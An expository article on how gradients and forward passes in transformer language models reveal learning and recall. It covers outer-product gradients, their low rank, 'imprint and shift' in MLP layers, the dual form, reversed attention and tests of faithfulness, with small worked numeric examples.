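# What gradients and forward passes each reveal about how language models learn and recall information

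## The two passes of a language model and the questions each can answer

A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). These probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers in its matrices, of which a large model has many billions. Engineers choose the architecture and the training procedure, and training then adjusts the weights over a large body of text to improve the predictions. The trained model can complete "The capital of France is", although no line of its code mentions France. Mechanistic interpretability studies the network's internals to find out how it came to do this.

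Researchers can observe two computations in a language model. The forward pass turns a prompt into scores for the next token, and it runs whenever anyone uses the model. The backward pass runs when someone needs derivatives, mainly during training. It starts from the error at the output and works back through the layers to compute gradients, which give the direction to change each weight to reduce the error.

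### From a prompt to scores

*Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024), a study of what gradients contain, uses the prompt "Lionel Messi plays for". If each word is one token, the model looks up four tokens in a table and obtains a vector of $d$ numbers for each position. In the largest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, $d$ is 1,600.

These vectors are the starting values of the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer reads and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) set out this view in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The stream does no processing of its own. It is the running sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added so far, and the layers communicate only through it. Elhage and colleagues worked on toy models with at most two layers and no MLP layers, but the sum holds for models of any depth.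 For position $i$, one block of a Transformer (the architecture behind nearly all current language models) computes

$$x_i' = x_i + \mathrm{Attn}(x_{\le i}), \qquad x_i^{\text{next}} = x_i' + \mathrm{MLP}(x_i').$$

The equations here leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step before each layer.

Attention is the part that moves information between positions. An attention layer consists of several heads, and each head computes

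$$a_i = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{x_i W_Q\,(X_{\le i} W_K)^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{head}_i = \sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O .$$

Here $X_{\le i}$ stacks the vectors up to position $i$, $d_k$ is the dimension of the vectors the head compares, and softmax turns scores into positive weights that sum to one. The weights $a_{ij}$ determine which earlier positions the head reads from, and the matrices $W_V W_O$ determine what information it takes from them and how that information is transformed. At the position of "for", a head with most of its weight on "Messi" adds a transformed copy of part of the Messi vector to the stream.

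The MLP layer then works on each position separately. It has a first matrix $W_1$, a nonlinear function $f$ and a second matrix $W_2$:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = f(xW_1)\,W_2 = \sum_u f(x\cdot k_u)\,v_u ,$$

where $k_u$ is the $u$-th column of $W_1$ and $v_u$ the $u$-th row of $W_2$. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, explain the common reading of this sum as a memory. Each $k_u$ is a key that responds to some pattern in the stream, and the strength of the response decides how much of the value $v_u$ the layer adds. One could imagine a key for Messi with a value that favours the name of his club. Real units are rarely so tidy: many respond to several concepts that have nothing to do with each other, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field.

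After the last block, an output matrix $D$ turns the final vector at "for" into one score per token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Because the final vector is a sum, the scores are a sum too:

$$s = x_n^{\text{final}} D = x_n^{\text{start}} D + \sum_{\text{heads}} \mathrm{head}_n D + \sum_{\text{MLPs}} \mathrm{MLP}_n D .$$

Each component therefore contributes directly to the score of, say, "Barcelona", and anyone with access to the weights can compute that contribution. Layer normalisation complicates the calculation because its scaling factor depends on the whole sum. A component can also affect the score indirectly, by adding something that a later layer uses, and the direct contribution doesn't include this effect.

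The same output matrix gives a cheap way to look inside. The logit lens, a method from 2020, applies it to a vector $x$ from the middle of the network as though that vector were the last one:

$$\mathrm{LL}(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{ln}_f(x)\,D\big),$$

with $\mathrm{ln}_f$ the model's final layer normalisation. The result is a list of tokens with probabilities. The formula accepts any vector of width $d$, and Katz and colleagues could therefore apply it to vectors from the backward pass. Its readings are not equally good everywhere: *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that it failed to give plausible predictions for the models BLOOM and GPT-Neo.

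These are the textbook forms of the layers, and newer models vary them. For example, Llama 3 uses a gated MLP layer, and DeepSeek-V3 uses a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only some of many parallel MLPs.

### From an error to gradients

Suppose that an older model gives "Barcelona" a probability of 0.60 and "Paris" 0.02. Now somebody wants it to answer "Paris", the city of the club that Messi joined in 2021. That makes "Paris" the target token $t$, and the cross-entropy loss measures how far off the model is:

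$$L = -\ln p[t] = -\ln 0.02 \approx 3.9 .$$

The loss would be zero if "Paris" had probability one. This example uses a single target for simplicity. In ordinary training, every token of the text is the target for the position before it, and the loss is the average over all of them.

The derivative of the loss with respect to a token's score is $p[k]-1$ for the target and $p[k]$ for every other token, which gives $-0.98$ for "Paris" and $+0.60$ for "Barcelona". Raising the score for "Paris" and lowering the score for "Barcelona" therefore reduces the loss.

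Backpropagation extends this to the inside of the network by the chain rule, according to which the derivative of a composite function is the product of the derivatives of its parts. Let one matrix in the model compute $z = xW$ at one token position, and write

$$\delta = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z}$$

for the derivative of the loss with respect to that output. This is the backward error vector; the papers call it the vector-Jacobian product, or VJP. If the backward pass has already found $\delta$, the error at the input is $\delta W^\top$, and that becomes the starting point for whatever came before. A nonlinearity multiplies each entry by its slope. The additions in the residual stream let the error through unchanged, so the vector that arises at the top of the network reaches every layer below, with further terms from each layer on the way. Attention carries it sideways as well, from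 "for" back to "Messi" and the other positions that a head drew on.

The gradient of the weights now takes one line. Since $z_k = \sum_j x_j W_{jk}$, the derivative of the loss with respect to a single weight is $x_j\delta_k$, and for the whole matrix

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = x^\top \delta .$$

This is an outer product, which multiplies every entry of $x$ by every entry of $\delta$. With $x=(2,0)$ and $\delta=(-0.5,\,0.1)$, the gradient has the rows $(-1,\,0.2)$ and $(0,\,0)$. The second row is zero regardless of the error because the second input is zero. For a prompt with several tokens, the gradient is the sum of the outer products at all positions. A step of plain gradient descent then replaces $W$ with $W-\eta\, x^\top\delta$, where the learning rate $\eta$ is a small positive number.

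So the gradient depends on both passes, since one of its two factors is the input the matrix received during the forward pass. Katz and colleagues base "imprint and shift", their account of what a training step does to an MLP layer, on this fact.

### Parameter gradients and activation gradients

The word "gradient" has two meanings in this literature, which are often confused. A parameter gradient is the derivative of the loss with respect to the weights, and shows how training would change them. An activation gradient is the derivative of an output or a loss with respect to an internal vector, and measures how sensitive the result is to that vector. The backward error vector is an activation gradient, and multiplying it by the forward input gives the parameter gradient, so a single backward pass produces both.

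A model with two routes to one score is enough to show how the two passes differ. Let $s = a\,u + b\,v$, with activations $a=1$ and $b=2$ and weights $u=3$ and $v=0$.

| | Route through $u$ | Route through $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the score | 3 | 0 |
| Activation gradient ($\partial s/\partial a$, $\partial s/\partial b$) | 3 | 0 |
| Parameter gradient ($\partial s/\partial u$, $\partial s/\partial v$) | 1 | 2 |

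The route through $u$ produced the entire score, and the activation gradient is large there. But a training step would change $v$ twice as much as $u$ because $v$ had the larger input, even though $v$ contributed nothing to the score. So "the gradient is large at layer 12" can mean either that the answer depends on what layer 12 computes or that training would change layer 12's weights a lot.

Activation gradients do not need a training target. One can differentiate the model's own score for "Barcelona" with respect to the vector for "Messi" without changing any weights. The length of that derivative is a common measure of sensitivity, and its dot product with the vector, known as gradient times input, is a rough estimate of importance. Ferrando and colleagues note a known weakness called saturation. Where a function has flattened out, its derivative is close to zero even if the input pushed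 it there.

### Recall, change and storage

Three questions are easy to confuse: which components the model uses to recall Messi's club, what a training step on this sentence would change, and which weights hold the fact. Any inference from the answer to one question to the answer to another needs its own argument.

What a model recalls does not tell us how training would change it, first because the forward pass does not depend on the target. The model does the same computation on "Lionel Messi plays for" whether the target is "Paris" or "Barcelona", yet the two targets give different gradients. Second, when the model already gives the right answer a probability near one, the error at the output is near zero, and so is the gradient of every weight. A tiny gradient can therefore be a sign that the model has learned something very well. *Understanding or Memorizing?* (2026), a study of how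 language models choose German definite articles, found that predictions of the correct article were often so confident that their gradients nearly vanished, and training a tool on those gradients became unstable. The study instead used gradients for alternative articles, to which the models gave low probability.

The change a gradient step would make is also weak evidence about storage, because the gradient describes only one small move from the current weights. The model learned the old association with Barcelona over many steps, from many sentences, while the token vectors were still changing. Katz and colleagues list this among the limits of their analysis, which covers single edits with fixed token vectors and plain gradient descent. Optimisers such as Adam rescale the step for each weight separately, so the change is no longer a simple sum of outer products.

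The most tempting mistake is to infer where a fact is stored from evidence about how it is recalled. Suppose that switching off one attention head at "for" stops the model from giving the right answer. The head may only have carried the club's name from the position of "Messi", where an MLP layer had supplied it. Causal tracing, which corrupts a prompt and restores single activations to see which of them bring the answer back, also locates activations that matter on that prompt. Concluding that particular weights store the fact requires a further inference. Barez and colleagues add that a model can hold the same information in several places, so a component with a strong effect may be a small part of the mechanism. They also argue that finding a mechanism, even with causal tests, does not guarantee control over the behaviour.

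The presence of information also does not show that the model uses it. A probe, a small classifier that researchers train on internal vectors, may detect Messi's nationality in the stream at "for" even if no later layer uses it.

### When an explanation is faithful

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing people find it, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its result. The distinction matters for methods that output words. If the logit lens shows "team" in the middle of the Messi prompt, the reading is immediately plausible, but its plausibility is not evidence that the model used anything like the concept of a team. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human judgement of an explanation's quality.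 They also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simpler than the model will fail on some input.

One way to measure those degrees is by prediction. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which deals with models' explanations of their own answers, proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. This test is a bit too lenient for claims about the inside of a network, because a wrong account of the mechanism can still predict outputs well. A stricter test is whether the explanation predicts what happens when somebody interferes with the mechanism.

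An explanation of recall is faithful, then, to the degree that it describes the computation that produced the answer in the forward pass. The test leaves the weights alone and changes activations. If an MLP layer at "Messi" supplies the club, then putting in that layer's output from a prompt about another player should make the answer follow the other player. Barez and colleagues give two scores for a set of components $S$, where $M$ is the model's average performance on the behaviour in question:

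$$\text{necessity} = 1-\frac{M(\text{without } S)}{M(\text{intact})}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{M(\text{with only } S)}{M(\text{intact})}.$$

"Without" $S$ means replacing its real activations with reference values. If a model names the right club for 80% of players, but only 20% after $S$ is removed, the necessity of $S$ is 0.75. This score means little until researchers compare it with the effect of removing random components of the same size and check that the loss is specific to clubs. A low score is also ambiguous, because the model may have used a second copy of the information when $S$ was removed.

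The choice of reference values and prompts is also part of the claim. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats every such score as an average over a stated set of inputs and a stated set of interventions, and the score may differ for other sets. Published work is often imprecise about this. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined ten hand-picked interpretability papers that make causal claims and found that none has a section stating the assumptions behind those claims. Two human coders checked 30 papers and found a similar pattern, though some of the exact counts depended on the coding rules.

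A claim about storage calls for changes to the weights, with tests on other phrasings of the fact and on unrelated facts.

An explanation of learning is faithful to the degree that it describes how training changed the model. To test this, the experimenter has to change the text or the target, or block part of the backward pass, then train again from the same start and compare the results. *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?* (2026) does this in a model with four layers and a width of 32. It limits the error passing back through the LM head, the output matrix $D$, to 16, 8 or 4 directions, without changing the forward computation or the head's own update. After 600 training steps the validation loss was 2.32, 2.33 and 2.45, against 2.25 with ordinary training. Narrowing the head in the forward pass did more harm, with losses of 2.40, 2.44 and 2.55, so the backward restriction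 accounts for somewhat less than half of the damage at 16 directions and about two thirds at 4. How far these results apply to large models is unknown. Studying the forward pass at the start of training could not have revealed the effect of the backward restriction, because the restricted and ordinary models have identical forward passes when their weights are the same.

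## What one gradient step writes into the weights

At one token position, the gradient of a weight matrix is the outer product of the input the matrix received and the backward error vector at its output. This is enough to derive what a step of plain gradient descent changes in a layer and how far the change carries over to other prompts. Katz and colleagues derived both for the simplest kind of training, a single edit that takes one step on one prompt with one target token after its last word.

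### The rank of the gradient

For a prompt of $n$ tokens, the gradient is the sum of $n$ such products:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i^\top \delta_i .$$

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions among its rows. Every row of the product $x_i^\top\delta_i$ is a multiple of $\delta_i$, so the product has rank one, or rank zero if either vector is zero. The gradient for a prompt of $n$ tokens is a sum of $n$ such products, each of which adds at most one to the rank, so the gradient has rank at most $n$, however large the matrix is.

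GPT-2 medium, the 24-layer version of GPT-2, splits "Lionel Messi plays for" into six tokens, because it breaks "Lionel" into "L", "ion" and "el". Each of its MLP matrices has 1,024 × 4,096 entries, about 4.2 million, but six pairs of vectors, one for each token, determine its whole gradient. Together they contain fewer than 31,000 numbers. This makes the gradient readable. In the first MLP matrix, for example, each of the gradient's 4,096 columns is a mixture of the same six inputs, so a researcher can look at those six instead.

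Mitchell and colleagues observed that an MLP layer's gradient for a single input has low rank, and their editing method, MEND, uses this property. Katz and colleagues later extended the observation to a whole prompt and predicted the gradient's rank. Their measurements on GPT-2 and Llama 2 matched the prediction with few exceptions.

The rank falls below $n$ when some of the inputs or error vectors are zero or are linear combinations of the others. In a single edit, it drops to one at the last block's MLP layer. The error enters only at the last position and can reach earlier positions only through attention. No attention layer comes after this MLP layer, so its error vectors are zero at every position except the last. In ordinary training, each position has its own target and its own error, so this special case does not arise.

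### The error that enters at the top

The backward pass starts at the output matrix $D$. Its column for token $k$, written $e_k$ here, is that token's embedding: the direction in which the final vector has to move to raise the token's score fastest. Carrying the derivatives of the loss with respect to the scores back through $D$ multiplies each embedding by the derivative for its token. The sum is the first backward error vector, which for a target $t$ is

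$$\delta = (p[t]-1)\,e_t + \sum_{k\neq t} p[k]\,e_k .$$

Gradient descent subtracts errors, so the negative coefficient on the target adds the target's embedding, and the positive coefficients subtract the embeddings of all other tokens in proportion to their probability.

The same vector has a shorter form. Since the probabilities sum to one,

$$\delta = \sum_{k} p[k]\,e_k - e_t ,$$

which is the average embedding under the model's current prediction minus the embedding of the target.

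By this formula, the target dominates the vector, as Katz and colleagues describe, only if the other tokens' coefficients are spread over thousands of tokens with unrelated embeddings. Those coefficients always add up to $1-p[t]$, the size of the target's coefficient, but when they are spread this way, their contributions largely cancel. If the model is almost sure of one wrong answer, that answer's embedding has nearly the same weight as the target's, and the error vector is close to the difference of the two.

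A vocabulary of three tokens is enough for a complete calculation. Let the embeddings be $A=(1,0)$, $B=(0,1)$ and $C=(-1,0)$, let the model give them probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and let the target be $B$. Then

$$\delta = 0.7\,(1,0) - 0.8\,(0,1) + 0.1\,(-1,0) = (0.6,\,-0.8),$$

a vector of length 1. It contains almost as much of $A$ as of $B$.

### Imprint and shift

The error vector meets the second MLP matrix $W_2$ first. Write $h=f(xW_1)$ for the input of that matrix, which is the list of the activations of the layer's units. The gradient is $h^\top\delta$, and a step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the value vector $v_u$ of unit $u$ to

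$$v_u - \eta\,h_u\,\delta .$$

Each value moves along the same line, by an amount proportional to how active its unit was. If the same input comes in again, the layer's output changes by

$$-\eta \sum_u h_u^2\,\delta = -\eta\,\lVert h\rVert^2\,\delta .$$

Because the activations are squared, every active unit pushes the layer's output in the same direction, even when its activation is negative. Some nonlinearities, such as the GELU function in GPT-2, allow slightly negative activations. The gradient step moves the values of those units away from the target, but multiplying that change by the negative activation reverses its direction. The step therefore displaces the layer's output by a negative multiple of the error vector, which Katz and colleagues call the "shift".

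In the example, let the MLP layer be the last one, with input $h=(2,0,1)$ to its second matrix and a step size of 0.1. The first unit's value moves by $(-0.12,\,0.16)$, the third's moves by $(-0.06,\,0.08)$, and the second's does not change. The squared length of $h$ is 5, so the output moves by $-0.1\cdot 5\cdot(0.6,-0.8)=(-0.3,\,0.4)$. A token's score changes by the dot product of this movement with the token's embedding.

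| Token | Probability before | Coefficient in the error | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | 0.700 | +0.7 | −0.3 | 0.545 |
| $B$ (target) | 0.200 | −0.8 | +0.4 | 0.313 |
| $C$ | 0.100 | +0.1 | +0.3 | 0.142 |

The target's score rises, as it should. $C$'s score also rises, although its coefficient is positive and lowering its score would have reduced the loss. This happens because $C$'s embedding points in exactly the opposite direction to $A$'s, so a step that moves the output away from $A$ also moves it towards $C$.

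Side effects of this kind are unavoidable in a real model. The score of token $k$ changes by $-\eta\lVert h\rVert^2\,(\delta\cdot e_k)$, which matches the token's own coefficient only if all embeddings are mutually perpendicular and have the same length. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, but even in its largest version, which has 1,600 dimensions, no more than that many embeddings could be mutually perpendicular. The side effect is usually less perverse than in the example because related tokens tend to have similar embeddings, so raising the score of "Paris" also raises the score of "France".

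The first MLP matrix comes next. Its inputs are the vectors $x$ from the residual stream, and its error vector has one entry per unit. By the chain rule the entry for unit $u$ is

$$\delta^{(1)}_u = f'(x\cdot k_u)\,(\delta\cdot v_u),$$

the slope of the nonlinearity times the overlap between the unit's value and the error. The step changes the key $k_u$ to $k_u-\eta\,\delta^{(1)}_u\,x$. In other words, it adds a copy of the input to the key or subtracts one, and $\delta^{(1)}_u$ decides which and how much. This is the "imprint".

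In the formula for $\delta^{(1)}_u$, the sign of $\delta\cdot v_u$ determines whether a unit's key moves towards the input or away from it. If the unit's value points against the error, the unit was helping the target. Then $\delta\cdot v_u$ is negative and the key moves towards the input, so the unit will respond more strongly next time. The key moves away if the value points along the error, because the unit was favouring the wrong tokens. Suppose in the example the first unit has the value $(0.5,0)$, which favours $A$, and the third has $(0,0.5)$, which favours $B$. With the common nonlinearity ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero and has slope 1 above zero, the entries of $\delta^{(1)}$ are 0.3 for the first unit and −0.4 for the third. The step subtracts 0.03 copies of $x$ from the first key and adds 0.04 copies to the third. When a unit is off, as the second is here, the slope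 is zero, so its key doesn't change, and neither does its value.

The gradient step adds the input to some keys and subtracts it from others, depending on the values the units had before the step. "Imprint" is therefore a slightly misleading name, because it suggests that the layer records its input.

The outer products are exact, and so are the output changes if only the matrix in question is updated. When both matrices change, the combined effect includes a small additional term in $\eta^2$, and in a full training step all the other layers also change and alter each other's inputs. The claim that the shift goes towards the target's embedding follows directly only at the last MLP layer, where the error vector is the one from the formula above. At lower layers, the last position still receives a copy of that vector through the residual stream, but every layer in between adds terms whose size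 the derivation doesn't bound. Earlier positions such as "Messi" receive no copy, only what attention carries back to them. Katz and colleagues had to measure whether the target is still visible there.

### What the step does to other prompts

A model that has taken this step will also see other text. Let a different prompt send the input $h'$ to the same matrix $W_2$. The output for it changes by

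$$-\eta\,(h\cdot h')\,\delta .$$

The output shifts in the same direction as for the trained prompt, by an amount that depends on the dot product of the two inputs. In the example, the input $(1,1,0)$ has a dot product of 2 with the trained input $(2,0,1)$, whose dot product with itself is 5, so the output moves by $(-0.12,\,0.16)$, two fifths of the full shift. The input $(0,1,0)$ has a dot product of 0 with the trained input, so its output doesn't move. For a training prompt with several tokens, the shift is $-\eta$ times the sum of $(h_i\cdot h')\,\delta_i$ over all positions.

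The rule explains both the wanted and the unwanted effects of an edit. After an edit that makes "Lionel Messi plays for" continue with "Paris", a paraphrase of the sentence also moves towards "Paris" to the degree that it produces similar activations in the edited layer. The same is true of a sentence about another footballer. Only differences in how the lower layers represent the two prompts can separate these cases. The first MLP matrix follows the same rule, with $x\cdot x'$ in place of $h\cdot h'$. Because vectors in the residual stream have many negative entries, this overlap can be negative, and then the step has the opposite effect on the other prompt.

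Applying the rule to every step of training in turn gives what Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, call the dual form of a linear layer. Plain gradient descent starts from some initial matrix $W_0$ and subtracts one outer product after another, so the trained layer computes

$$xW = xW_0 - \sum_{s} \eta_s\,(x_s\cdot x)\,\delta_s ,$$

where $s$ runs over every input the layer received in training with a loss attached. This is the same computation as attention without the softmax. The new input $x$ is the query, the training inputs $x_s$ are the keys, and the scaled errors $-\eta_s\delta_s$ are the values that the layer retrieves. Irie and colleagues claim no novelty for the mathematics. Aizerman and colleagues had pointed out the equivalence in 1964 for the perceptron, an early neural network with a single output.

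In the dual form, the memory has one entry per training event, whereas in the key-value reading of the MLP layer it has one entry per unit, and training determines what each entry contains. The dual form holds for any linear layer, including the projections inside attention. The two views can be combined, because each key $k_u$ of the MLP layer is its initial value plus a weighted sum of all the inputs that training added to it.

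An input perpendicular to every training input therefore gets the output $xW_0$, as though the layer had never been trained. In the dual form, as Irie and colleagues put it, nothing is "forgotten", because each training event keeps its own term in the sum. But these terms can cancel. Suppose that after the step in the example, a second step stores the key $(1,1,0)$ with the value $(0.06,\,-0.08)$. For the input $(1,1,0)$, the first event contributes $(-0.12,\,0.16)$ and the second contributes $(0.12,\,-0.16)$, so the output is again $xW_0$. Both events are still in the sum, but the output for this input gives no evidence of either. Irie and colleagues attribute this limit to retrieval, because the layer can only weight its stored events by a plain dot product.

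The weights alone don't identify the events either, because many different lists of outer products add up to the same matrix. Recovering the right list requires a record of training, which grows with every token. Each error $\delta_s$ in that record also depends on what the whole network was computing at step $s$. The dual form therefore describes a layer's past updates exactly, but it can't predict the next error without running the network.

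### Why a well-known fact leaves a small gradient

The formula for the first error vector also explains why the gradient nearly vanishes on facts the model has already learned. The target's coefficient has size $1-p[t]$ and the other coefficients add up to the same number, so

$$\lVert\delta\rVert \le 2\,(1-p[t])\,\max_k \lVert e_k\rVert .$$

As the probability of the target approaches one, the error vector shrinks toward zero. In the three-token example, suppose the probabilities of $A$, $B$ and $C$ are 0.005, 0.99 and 0.005, with $B$ still the target. The contributions of $A$ and $C$ cancel, and the error vector is $(0,\,-0.01)$. Its length is 0.01 instead of 1. With the same input $(2,0,1)$ and the same step size, the output moves by $(0,\,0.005)$, a hundredth of the earlier distance.

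The lower layers can't make up for this because, for a given forward pass, every step of the backward pass is linear. Each step multiplies the error by matrices and slopes and adds the results. If the error at the top is one hundredth as long, the errors everywhere below are also one hundredth as long, so the parameter gradients in every matrix of the model are one hundredth as large.

The dual form shows how a sentence can have a small gradient now even though earlier training on it had a large effect. When the model was first trained on the sentence, it gave the target a low probability, so the error was large and the step added a large term to the weights. Each later repetition added a smaller term. The current gradient measures only the next term in the sum, not how much the earlier terms contribute to the answer.

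This effect depends on the loss and the chosen target. If the target for the confident model in the example is $A$ instead of $B$, the error vector is $(0,0.99)-(1,0)=(-1,\,0.99)$, with a length of about 1.4. If we differentiate the score of $B$ instead of the loss, the derivative with respect to the final vector is the embedding $(0,1)$, which has length 1 regardless of the model's confidence.

### Reversed attention

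The outer-product rule also applies to all four weight matrices of an attention head. The output matrix $W_O$ behaves like the second MLP matrix, in that a gradient step shifts its output against the error. The gradients of the query and key matrices are harder to analyze because the softmax comes between these matrices and the head's output. In *Reversed Attention*, Katz and Wolf (2024) analyzed these gradients and found a second attention matrix in them.

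Let $\delta_i$ now be the error at the head's output at position $i$. If the attention weight $a_{ij}$ on the transformed vector $x_jW_VW_O$ grew slightly while the others stayed the same, the loss would change at the rate

$$g_{ij} = \delta_i\cdot(x_jW_VW_O).$$

A negative $g_{ij}$ means that the information at position $j$ would reduce the loss. But the weights can't change independently, since the softmax makes them sum to one. Raising the raw score of position $j$ raises $a_{ij}$ and lowers all the others in proportion to their size. Let $z_{ij}$ be the raw score. The derivative of the softmax is $\partial a_{im}/\partial z_{ij}=a_{im}(\mathbb{1}[m=j]-a_{ij})$, and the chain rule gives

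$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_{ij}} = a_{ij}\Big(g_{ij}-\sum_m a_{im}\,g_{im}\Big), \qquad R_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_{ij}} .$$

The factor $1/\sqrt{d_k}$ comes from scaling the raw scores in the forward pass. The term in brackets compares position $j$ with the average of what the head currently reads. The matrix $R$ is the reversed attention.

Katz and Wolf chose the name because $R$ has the shape and role of an attention matrix. Like the forward matrix, it is zero wherever position $j$ comes after position $i$. The backward pass also uses it to mix vectors. The error of the query $q_i$ is $\sum_j R_{ij}k_j$, a weighted sum of keys, and the error of the key $k_j$ is $\sum_{i\ge j} R_{ij}q_i$, a weighted sum of queries. But forward weights are positive and sum to one in each row, while the entries of $R$ can be positive or negative and sum to zero in each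 row, because the brackets are deviations from an average.

A negative entry $R_{ij}$ means that training raises the attention from $i$ to $j$. Gradient descent subtracts the error, so the query $q_i$ moves towards the key $k_j$ and the key towards the query, and their dot product grows. (One sentence in Katz and Wolf's discussion gives the sign the other way round, but their diagram of the mechanism and their later examples agree with the derivation.)

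Their main example is the prompt "Cherry tomato is a type of" in GPT-2 small, with "tomato" as the target. They chose it because the answer already appears in the prompt. They looked at the head in layer 11 that has the second-largest reversed attention in the model. In the forward pass, this head attends mostly to the line break at the start of the text, as heads often do when they find nothing relevant to copy. In the reversed attention, by contrast, the row for "of" stands out, and within it the entry for "tomato". Training would move the query of "of" towards the key of "tomato" and away from the key of the line break.

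Invented numbers show how the formula produces this pattern. Let the head at "of" give 0.6 of its attention to the line break, 0.3 to "tomato" and 0.1 to the remaining tokens. Let $g$ be −1 for "tomato" and 0 for everything else. The average is −0.3, and the entries of $R$, before scaling, are

$$0.6\cdot 0.3 = 0.18, \qquad 0.3\cdot(-0.7) = -0.21, \qquad 0.1\cdot 0.3 = 0.03 .$$

The line break is neutral in itself. It gets a positive entry, and so loses attention, only because that attention would be more useful on "tomato".

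When Katz and Wolf changed the target to "cherry", the same head still had one of the largest reversed attention matrices, but the prominent entry moved to the key of "Cherry". In GPT-2 XL they used the prompt "I like Italy and France. I visited the city of". With "Paris" as the target, one head received a negative entry for "France" and a positive one for "Italy", and with "Rome" the signs were reversed. The forward attention was identical in both cases because it doesn't depend on the target. Reversed attention therefore adds information that forward attention can't provide about which tokens in the context training would connect to a given answer. However, these heads and prompts were hand-picked, and Katz and Wolf caution that such a map does not necessarily explain what a head does in the model. It describes how gradient descent would repurpose the head. They tested separately whether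 the heads with the largest matrices also matter for the current answer, by switching heads off and on.

The factor $a_{ij}$ makes a head slow to learn to read from a position to which it gives little attention. If the head in the invented example gave "tomato" only 0.003 of its attention, the entry for "tomato" would be about −0.003, seventy times smaller, even though the information would be just as useful. If all the attention is on one position, the average equals that position's $g$ and the whole row is zero. This is consistent with a head that Katz and Wolf show from Meta's OPT-350m, which attends only to the first token and has an almost empty reversed attention.

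### What the derivations leave out

Both papers omit layer normalisation. The rank result and the overlap rule still hold when it is included, since they apply to whatever inputs and errors a matrix receives, but the formula for the first error vector changes. Backpropagation through the final normalisation divides the error by the size of the residual stream vector and removes the error's component along that vector, because rescaling the vector doesn't change the output. The last MLP layer therefore receives a rescaled sum of embeddings without that component.

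GPT-2 adds a bias vector to the output of each matrix, and updating that bias changes the output even for inputs that don't overlap with the training input. The gradient of a bias is the error vector, whatever the input was. If the layer in the three-token example had a bias, the same step would move the output for $(0,1,0)$ by $(-0.06,\,0.08)$ and add the same amount to the output for every other input.

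Gated MLP layers, the usual choice in newer models, have two matrices in place of $W_1$. Llama 2, for example, computes $h=f(xW_g)\odot(xW_1)$, where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Both matrices receive the same input, so a step imprints copies of $x$ in both, while $W_2$ shifts as before. For unit $u$, the coefficient of the copy is $(\delta\cdot v_u)\,z_u\,f'(g_u)$ in the gate matrix $W_g$ and $(\delta\cdot v_u)\,f(g_u)$ in $W_1$, where $g_u$ and $z_u$ are the unit's entries in $xW_g$ and $xW_1$. Whether $W_g$ gains or loses a copy of the input thus depends on the sign of $z_u$ as well as on whether the unit's value helps the target. In attention, Katz and Wolf leave out rotary position embeddings, which Llama 2 and many other models use to rotate queries and keys according to their positions. With these embeddings, the matrix $R$ keeps its form, but the mixed keys and queries are rotated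 when they enter the errors.

Batching weakens the rank result the most. Training sums the gradients of many texts before each step, so the bound on the rank becomes the total number of tokens in the batch. Once that total exceeds the matrix's smaller dimension, which is 1,024 in GPT-2 medium, the bound adds no limit beyond the one set by the matrix's size. The gradient is still a sum of outer products, but it mixes thousands of unrelated inputs and errors, so no short list of vectors represents any one fact.

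The choice of optimiser changes the step. Adam, which in various versions is the standard choice for language models, keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Katz and colleagues point out that this doesn't change the error vectors but does change the rank and proportions of the update. The effect is clearest on the first step, when each average rests on a single gradient and the ratio is just that gradient's sign, so every weight with a nonzero gradient moves by the full learning rate. In the three-token example, plain gradient descent moved the output for $(2,0,1)$ by $(-0.3,\,0.4)$, while Adam with a learning rate of 0.1 would move it by $(-0.3,\,0.3)$, which no longer lies along the error vector.

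Taking the sign of each entry in a gradient can also raise its rank. The matrix with rows $(1,-1,-3)$, $(3,1,-1)$ and $(5,3,1)$ has rank two, as the gradient of a two-token prompt might. Its signs form a matrix with rows $(1,-1,-1)$, $(1,1,-1)$ and $(1,1,1)$, which has rank three.

The vanishing gradient of known facts needs the same qualification. For the confident model with probabilities 0.005, 0.99 and 0.005, the gradient is tiny but its signs are intact, and a first step of Adam moves the output by $(0,\,0.3)$, sixty times as far as plain gradient descent. This happens much less in the middle of a long run, because the running averages then contain the larger gradients of other text, and a tiny gradient stays tiny after the division. But when an edit uses a freshly started optimiser, a sentence that the model already completes correctly can change the weights about as much as one it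 gets wrong.

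## Reading gradients and weight changes as words

In theory, an MLP gradient for a short prompt consists of a few pairs of vectors. Researchers have found it fairly easy to turn such vectors into words in real models, but it is harder to say what those words are evidence of.

### From weight changes back to the training text

In an early experiment, researchers trained three-layer language models on WikiText2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and recorded the parameter gradients at every step. They then picked out individual weights that had changed unusually much and looked up which pieces of text had caused the changes.

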